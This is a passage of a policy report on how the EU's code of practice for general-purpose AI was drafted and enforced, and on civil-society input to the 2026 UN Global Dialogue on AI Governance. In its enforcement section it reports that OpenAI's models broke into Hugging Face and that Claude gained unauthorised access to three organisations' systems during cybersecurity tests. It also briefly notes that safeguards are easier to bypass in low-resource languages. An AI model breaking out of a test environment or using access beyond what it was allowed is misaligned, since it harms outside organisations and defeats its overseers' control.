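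Google and Microsoft asked EU governments in confidential papers to have discrimination moved to the optional group, using identical words, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained the papers. Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that the optional group was already too large. The chairs moved discrimination there in the third draft. That draft required a company to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 complained that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission to express concern.

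Two companies asked for a specific change and the next draft contained it, which suggests that the lobbying had an effect. But the chairs may have had a legal reason to agree. The companies argued that the draft went beyond the Act, and on this point their argument was reasonable. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much simpler software can also discriminate, as biased welfare systems have shown. No chair appears to have explained the change publicly, so it is impossible to say whether the lobbying or the legal argument mattered more.

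The final code names four risks that need particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025):

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination can still count as one, but only if a company first concludes that its model poses such a risk. Rights groups lost the specific duty, which would have been much easier to enforce than this general one.

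### What happened to outside evaluation and copyright

The provision for outside evaluation stayed in the code and became stronger. The first draft included a measure on assessment by independent experts, which companies resisted during the drafting, according to a non-profit representative who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the final rule as requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their most advanced models. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards.

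A company can skip the outside evaluation only if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already proven safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could try to interpret either exception too broadly. Even so, the rule is much firmer than the Seoul commitments, which left companies free to do without outside evaluators.

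Companies fought hardest over copyright. Early drafts would have required them to check whether datasets they obtained from others contained protected works. Google and Microsoft complained that this would force them to prove their innocence. In the third draft, the chairs asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets. They also replaced a ban on using models in ways that infringe copyright with a call for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringement.

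According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), the final copyright chapter has five measures, including one to identify and respect rights holders' objections when collecting material from the web. Writers had wanted developers to list the individual works they used. Nina George of the European Writers' Council argued that without such a list, authors cannot tell whether a company has respected their refusal. The Act requires a summary of training content, which may not be enough to show this.

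### Who had the chairs' attention

Model providers had more opportunities to speak to the chairs than anyone else. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had to rely mainly on larger meetings, where participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or comment in a chat. The organisers had promised minutes of the provider workshops, but people involved said these never reached the other participants.

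Civil-society groups had asked for their own workshop from early on. They got one after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council filed a complaint about the rushed timetable, and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would get weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying would let the Commission claim their approval.

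Corporate Europe Observatory also questioned the role of the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024, while the work was under way. Insiders said the consultants mostly prepared meetings and handled communications, but also summarised written comments for use in the drafting. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties could be a problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

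A second complaint concerned the last weeks of drafting. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a few leading US companies. Paul Nemitz had been a director and principal adviser at the Commission until that year, so he knew the institution well, but he and Oueslati were also arguing for a stricter code. If they are right, the other participants could no longer see the text they were trying to influence.

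The companies thought they had too little influence. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the Act. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code that spring. An industry comment published by Project DISCO said the drafting had gone "off track" early by departing from the Act.

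*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage through the same channels. The second claim contradicts the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a reasonable justification for consulting them separately. In a statement carried by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but still considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

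Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise. The Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission included it while giving the companies direct access. One civil-society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, and only the companies could threaten to leave with much effect.

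### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. On 1 August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. It is unclear why the number fell.

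| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 12 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Apple, DeepSeek and others |

The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the total number of signatories matters less than whether those companies signed. Most of the leading American developers signed that chapter. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the final text existed, so its decision cannot have depended entirely on the wording. Meta and xAI must still meet the legal duties, but have to show compliance by other means for any part they did not sign.

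### What signatories have changed

Signatories must keep a safety framework, assign responsibility for risks and protect whistleblowers. They must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must keep safety records for at least ten years, but have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is needed to reduce risks.

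That makes the code's effects hard for outsiders to see. Mistral, for example, had not published its safety framework by June 2026 but may have given it to the AI Office. The regulator may therefore have gained information that the public still lacks.

Companies have made some changes public. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Google DeepMind added manipulation, one of the code's four named risks, to its framework. These steps fit the code, but a company can describe existing work in a regulator's terms without doing anything new.

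*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the code's safety measures with what companies already did. The chairs had said that they drew on the best industry practice. Part of the code is therefore a stricter version of promises that the leading companies had already made, and their following it is weak evidence that they changed their behaviour. The code could change more at companies that had done less.

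### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalize providers. It held private "technical compliance dialogues" with them instead, and still prefers to start with these, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

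The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers and covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the dialogues.

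OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests because a testing partner had accidentally given it a real internet connection. The Commission then sent both companies further requests, asking how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how their risk assessments had changed. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

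In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not fined any company under the rules for general-purpose models.

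The Act may not cover failures during internal testing, since it exempts some research. The code may help the Commission argue that it does. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025), including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that evaluation is integral to the entire life of a model. They would find it awkward to argue that their duties begin only when a product goes on sale.

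The AI Office has limited staff for such work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission is building secure test environments so it need not rely on companies' own results (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). These environments will be important because a regulator that only reads companies' answers has much the same problem as the researchers who scored the White House commitments.

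Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission also faces political pressure against early enforcement. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine against Google under a different law.

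Legislators meanwhile amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, adopted in 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The finished code probably helped preserve those powers, since nobody could argue that the models' providers had no guidance.

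### How much the law contributed

Companies took part mostly because of the law, which set a deadline and specified which companies had duties. A company that ignored the drafting would still have to meet the same obligations, under a text that others had written. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the law, whereas it would have had no obligations if it had refused to sign the voluntary commitments in Seoul.

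However, the legal duty to publish a training summary did not by itself make every company comply. A year after it took effect, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor discussed the matter with the AI Office. The AI Office sent formal requests only once it could punish companies for ignoring them. If many of those companies now publish summaries, the threat of a fine will be the most likely reason.

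The discussion supplied details that the Act does not specify, such as the four named risks and the access that outside evaluators need. Officials working alone might have written vaguer or technically unworkable rules. But the discussion also gave the companies chances to soften the text, partly because the Commission wanted their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have made the code generally valid without those signatures. By treating signatures as the measure of success, officials gave up some of the bargaining power they had under the law.

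The code has clearly reached adoption on the five-step scale, and it is a direct result of the drafting process, which existed to write it. Whether practice has changed is still known mostly to the companies and the AI Office, which has published no findings on any signatory. The code did not prevent the summer's break-ins, which occurred when the duties had applied for almost a year, though the AI Office could not yet enforce them when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A formal decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be the first public judgment on a signatory's conduct by an outsider with the power to demand evidence.

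## Civil-society meetings and the UN Global Dialogue of 2026

Civil-society groups got their own workshop on the EU code only when the text was nearly finished. Groups that depend on governments or companies for an invitation often have this problem, so some also hold their own meetings, where they set the agenda and choose the participants. In July 2026 many of them took their ideas to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state. They asked its co-chairs for specific measures, such as a list of AI uses that governments should ban. The points of agreement that the co-chairs published in September mostly match what governments already wanted.

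### The Athens Roundtable in London

The Future Society, one of the two non-profits that manage the red lines campaign, also organises the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The seventh edition, held in London on 4 December 2025 in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, drew 140 people. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), months of policy research, advocacy and coalition-building informed the agenda.

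Morning panels covered the abilities of frontier models, national policies and relations between governments. The afternoon had two narrower, closed sessions, one on unacceptable risks and the other on preparing for serious incidents. This format is close to Hung's recommendation, described in the first section, to hold specialised dialogues alongside broad ones.

Participants suggested that incident reports could show when an AI system was approaching or crossing a red line and provide evidence for drawing new ones. This was the most useful idea of the day, and it connected the two closed sessions. Participants also discussed common reporting formats, secure ways to share information and early warnings to regulators. The break-in at Hugging Face seven months later was the sort of incident they had in mind, but governments had still not agreed on a red line to judge it against.

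The participants did not assign this work to a government or set a date, so the roundtable counts as raising awareness under the four-part test. It reached the second step of the scale by producing a report and a summary of each closed session. The Future Society has also published a proposal for handling AI incidents across borders, but that is the organiser's own work, as is Concordia AI's monitoring platform.

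The speakers included Amandeep Singh Gill of the UN, officials from the European Commission and NATO, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. Anthropic is the only AI developer represented on the organisers' list of notable speakers, and nobody on the list is from a Chinese organisation. In their account of the event, the organisers name their partners but do not say who paid for it.

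### MAP-AI in New Delhi and Geneva

Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) is an initiative of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Centre for Communications Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi. After their programme during the New Delhi summit, the two organisations held another meeting on 8 July 2026, the day after the UN Dialogue ended. It was part of a larger gathering at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters.

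The Geneva meeting drew 180 people to six sessions. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 70 from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. Industry made up less than a tenth of participants, the reverse of the provider workshops on the EU code. That probably made it easier to criticise companies but harder to get commitments from them.

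None of the six categories is for people directly affected by AI, such as those who live near data centres, although some may have come with civil-society groups. Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the UN Dialogue, told the MAP-AI session that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had also been missing from the Dialogue, partly because of language barriers. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* says that several civil-society organisations reported having no chance to engage and described some of the UN's consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

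GNI's accounts of the Geneva convening do not identify who funded it either, including who paid for the venue and participants' travel. This matters because GNI's members include large technology companies, and because participants themselves called money the biggest and least-discussed part of the gap between rich and poor countries in AI.

The convening did have more specific results than the Athens Roundtable:

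| Product | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| A practical guide to human rights due diligence for teams that build AI products | The UN human rights office's B-Tech Project and the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility | Early 2027 |
| A report on AI safety in the Global South, meaning mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America | Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | In time for the Geneva summit of June 2027 |
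| A toolkit for public assemblies on AI | The Citizens' Track, a campaign described below | In preparation since September 2026 |

In human rights due diligence, a company looks for ways its products could harm people, acts to prevent that harm and checks whether its measures work. The guide will focus on products that companies build from existing foundation models. The safety report will cover the conditions in which people use AI, which its organisers think safety research has neglected. They point out, for example, that people can get round a model's safeguards much more easily in languages that make up little of its training data.

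The first two products each have a named owner and a rough date, which is more than most meetings in this report produced. But the owners are the session organisers, and no company has promised to use the guide.

### The UN's mandate and its scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. The General Assembly established both by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum that produces co-chairs' summaries and contributes to other UN reviews.

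The UN selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* reports that the members serve as individuals and that Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which covers much of the same subject. The panel's advantage is its formal link to governments, since it must present its findings at every Dialogue.

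The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. It found that AI was improving rapidly, especially at reasoning, coding and science, and that safeguards could not keep pace. It also identified risks including discrimination, cyberattacks and a future "superintelligence" that people might struggle to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

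Some participants at the MAP-AI session liked the report's argument that the spread of AI is not inevitable. Others thought the report put opportunities first and dealt too little with bias and local harms. In a related criticism, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, found that the panel and the Dialogue acknowledged harms such as the concentration of power but seldom identified the companies or governments responsible.

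### What governments and other groups wanted

The co-chairs, López and Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, began consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta.

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. The difference may be smaller than it sounds. The submission from CCG and GNI (2026) shows that the consultation form let respondents choose up to four priorities from a list, so a government that chose capacity-building could also have chosen safety.

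The governments prefer help with capacity because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and a ministry without computing power or trained staff cannot test a model built elsewhere. Other states and the UN can also provide capacity, whereas a safety rule for frontier models would depend mainly on the few countries where the developers are based.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its sessions covered the opportunities of AI, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. Attendance figures vary widely. Speaking the next day, Tammsaar gave a figure of 2,200 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

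Governments' statements revealed a deeper disagreement over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. According to EJIL: Talk!, the blog of an international law journal, the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights. Access to AI technology came up most consistently, and the blog's contributors considered it the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

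### Five requests and what became of them

Five coalitions of civil-society groups, including MAP-AI, published a joint read-out on 31 July. Many of its requests were about the co-chairs' forthcoming summary, which the coalitions said should acknowledge particular legal duties and risks (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026). The co-chairs finished the 18-page summary on 8 September (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

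In the summary, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them. The table compares five civil-society requests with these areas, where the co-chairs recorded the most agreement. A request that appears only in the summary's account of the discussions had supporters, but governments may not have broadly accepted it.

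| Request | Closest point in the areas of convergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build technical, institutional and human rights capacity | Countries need technical and institutional capacity as well as access to AI | Mostly adopted, but without human rights capacity |
| Recognise that human rights law already applies to AI, and call for due diligence by states and companies | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Softened |
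| Make a precautionary approach the baseline | AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks | Softened |
| List AI uses that governments should ban or suspend | None | Left out |
| Call for cooperation on who is legally liable for harm | None | Left out |

The wording on human rights is weaker than the request because it does not mention the law and "considered" does not require any action. A company that looked at the risks and released its product unchanged could say it had considered them. Speakers in the Dialogue had asked for more. In the UN's transcript of the human rights session, one speaker calls human rights law a binding framework and describes due diligence and impact assessments as "essential".

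The precautionary approach changed more than the table shows. Under that approach, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protective measures. Weighing opportunities against risks instead means a large expected benefit can justify going ahead while the danger is still poorly understood.

Civil society had asked for red lines at least four times. Global Partners Digital (2026) reports that in April it and five other groups named them as one of three priorities for a tightly focused agenda. In May the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) advised the Dialogue to issue recommendations on prohibited uses. On 3 July, three days before the opening, Global Partners Digital (2026) asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome, and the joint read-out repeated the request four weeks later. eTrade for all reported that panellists in Geneva also called for red lines.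 The co-chairs therefore knew about the idea, but governments had not agreed on it.

The proposed list helps explain why, since it included biometric mass surveillance and AI systems that enable lethal force, which some governments already use or are developing. The coalitions argued that a 2024 General Assembly resolution supported prohibitions, but governments can endorse that principle without accepting that it covers their own police or army. One group at the MAP-AI session suggested starting smaller, with something like a ban on child sexual exploitation material, and getting signatories within a year. That would be much easier to agree on, but it would not restrain the governments that most worry rights groups.

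Campaigners for children did somewhat better. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* reports that before the Dialogue, more than 120 organisations and experts asked governments to prohibit manipulative AI and to require proof before launch that systems likely to affect children were safe. The areas of convergence specifically mention protecting children from AI-related harms, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. The campaigners did not secure the requirement for proof of safety, which would have made companies test their products before launching them.

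Civil society's requests best matched the outcome on capacity, but this is poor evidence of its influence because governments had already made capacity their first priority. The requests that fared worst would have restricted governments or made companies pay for harm. The Dialogue reached the second step of the five-step scale by producing a document.

### Is a universal forum worth having?

The main argument for the UN Dialogue is legitimacy. The G7 and the OECD have limited memberships, and each summit host has much say over who takes part. At the UN, every government has equal standing, including governments of countries that import nearly all their AI. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, sees the combination of universal membership and political legitimacy as the UN's main advantage. A rule that all countries helped to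 write would also be harder to dismiss as an attempt by rich countries to protect their own companies.

He also sees the main weakness, which is that the more countries take part, the harder it is for them to agree on anything beyond what all of them already accept. The four areas of convergence illustrate this, since hardly any government would object to investing in skills or protecting children.

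Aneja and Gupta add that the Dialogue cannot turn what people say into enforceable commitments or hold powerful participants to account. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, stayed largely outside it. Aneja and Gupta also found that participants rarely discussed AI in warfare or domestic surveillance. Much of the evidence on AI's harms existed before the Dialogue, so they think another place to present it adds little unless somebody acts on it.

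Their proposed remedy does not depend entirely on the most powerful states, because the UN could help regulators and campaigners elsewhere with model disclosure requirements, purchasing standards and ways to gather evidence of harm. A health ministry could then refuse to buy a system if its developer would not disclose how well it worked in local languages. This seems more realistic than a global ban, although small countries have little bargaining power unless they buy together.

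Shortly before the Dialogue opened, *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposed a fair test of whether it was more than symbolic. A successful first session, in the paper's view, would end with a few priority workstreams, named leaders from different regions, a regular reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. The Dialogue has part of the reporting cycle, because the scientific panel must present its work every year. But the areas of convergence contain no workstreams or leaders, and participants at the MAP-AI session still could not tell how the organisers used their contributions.

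The forum is probably better suited to building AI capacity than to restraining frontier developers, because countries can share training and testing tools without the United States but need its cooperation to limit American models. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres for AI capacity-building in five regions, and Guterres has proposed a global fund, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Aneja and Gupta warn, however, that access to AI is not automatically good for a country. It can also give foreign companies more customers and increase exposure to systems that nobody has tested locally.

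### What the leaders of the safety session proposed

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI (PAI) led the Dialogue's work on safety. On 21 September, thirteen days after the co-chairs' summary, they published their own proposals in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They wanted developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents. These proposals go well beyond the areas of convergence, presumably because they did not need 163 delegations to agree.

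They also listed steps that they thought the UN could take immediately and without regret:

- **A formal channel for science.** The panel's evidence should enter the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027. At present the panel presents its findings, but scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other.
- **A common safety baseline.** The UN should assemble one from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and technical standards.
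- **A trust fund for participation.** The money would help poorer governments, researchers and civil-society groups attend, as a similar fund does for the UN's climate science panel.
- **Shared regulatory trials.** A small group of countries would test how their rules for AI work together and publish what they learned, as financial regulators already do for new products.

The trust fund is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can see whether it exists and whom it supports. It would also address a complaint that civil-society groups made repeatedly in Geneva. The common baseline is less certain to help. It would save governments from starting again, but the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and a baseline that copied them would have the same gap. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay demand agreed thresholds, which would close that gap if agreement could be reached.

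### The Citizens' Track

Most people will never attend a UN meeting, even if a fund brings more organisations there. The Citizens' Track proposes to hold hundreds of community assemblies around the world and connect them to decisions on AI. PAIRS, which works on public participation in AI, and a research centre at the Geneva Graduate Institute presented the plan at the Geneva convening. According to Citizens' Track on AI, about 30 groups support the plan, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the non-profit Connected by Data is its temporary secretariat.

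In each assembly, local people would learn about AI, discuss how it affects them and say what they want done. Communities could adapt the format to their own customs, including how they recruit participants and conduct discussions. A permanent link to institutions would then carry the results to "docking points", agreed places where a body such as the UN Dialogue or the next AI summit would receive them. The campaign wants the docking points ready for the meetings in New York and Geneva in 2027.

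The plan addresses one criticism that MSI Integrity made of older initiatives, that organisers rely on civil-society groups to speak for the affected people. But if every community chooses its own format, the results may be hard to compare, and a government could question whether a self-selected group represents anyone else. A stricter format with random selection would make the results easier to defend, but it would cost more and suit some communities badly. One breakout group at the MAP-AI session suggested publishing a casebook of such exercises, which would at least let officials see how each assembly reached its conclusions.

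The docking points will probably matter more than the number of assemblies, because officials can ignore the reports however many there are. A useful arrangement would require the Dialogue's co-chairs to answer each recommendation publicly and give reasons for any they reject. The campaign held workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for the assemblies, including one online and others in San Francisco and Washington. There is no sign yet that the UN has agreed to a docking point.

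### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the Geneva summit. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, and the scientific panel's next annual report will inform it. The meeting will be held back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development.

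The new co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, who could describe where they saw convergence in Geneva. This time, the co-chairs must hold talks in which governments themselves "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments still differ over the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, according to the first co-chairs' summary.

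The themes and the plan for the consultations were still open in mid-November. Guterres, the most prominent advocate of this work, leaves office at the end of December, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In their July read-out, the civil-society coalitions asked the co-chairs and the UN secretariat to keep holding regional and online consultations. They also asked the secretariat to give speakers two weeks' notice of changes and to help people from poorer countries get visas. Help with visas will matter more in New York, because participants will need permission to enter the United States, which largely stayed out of the first Dialogue.
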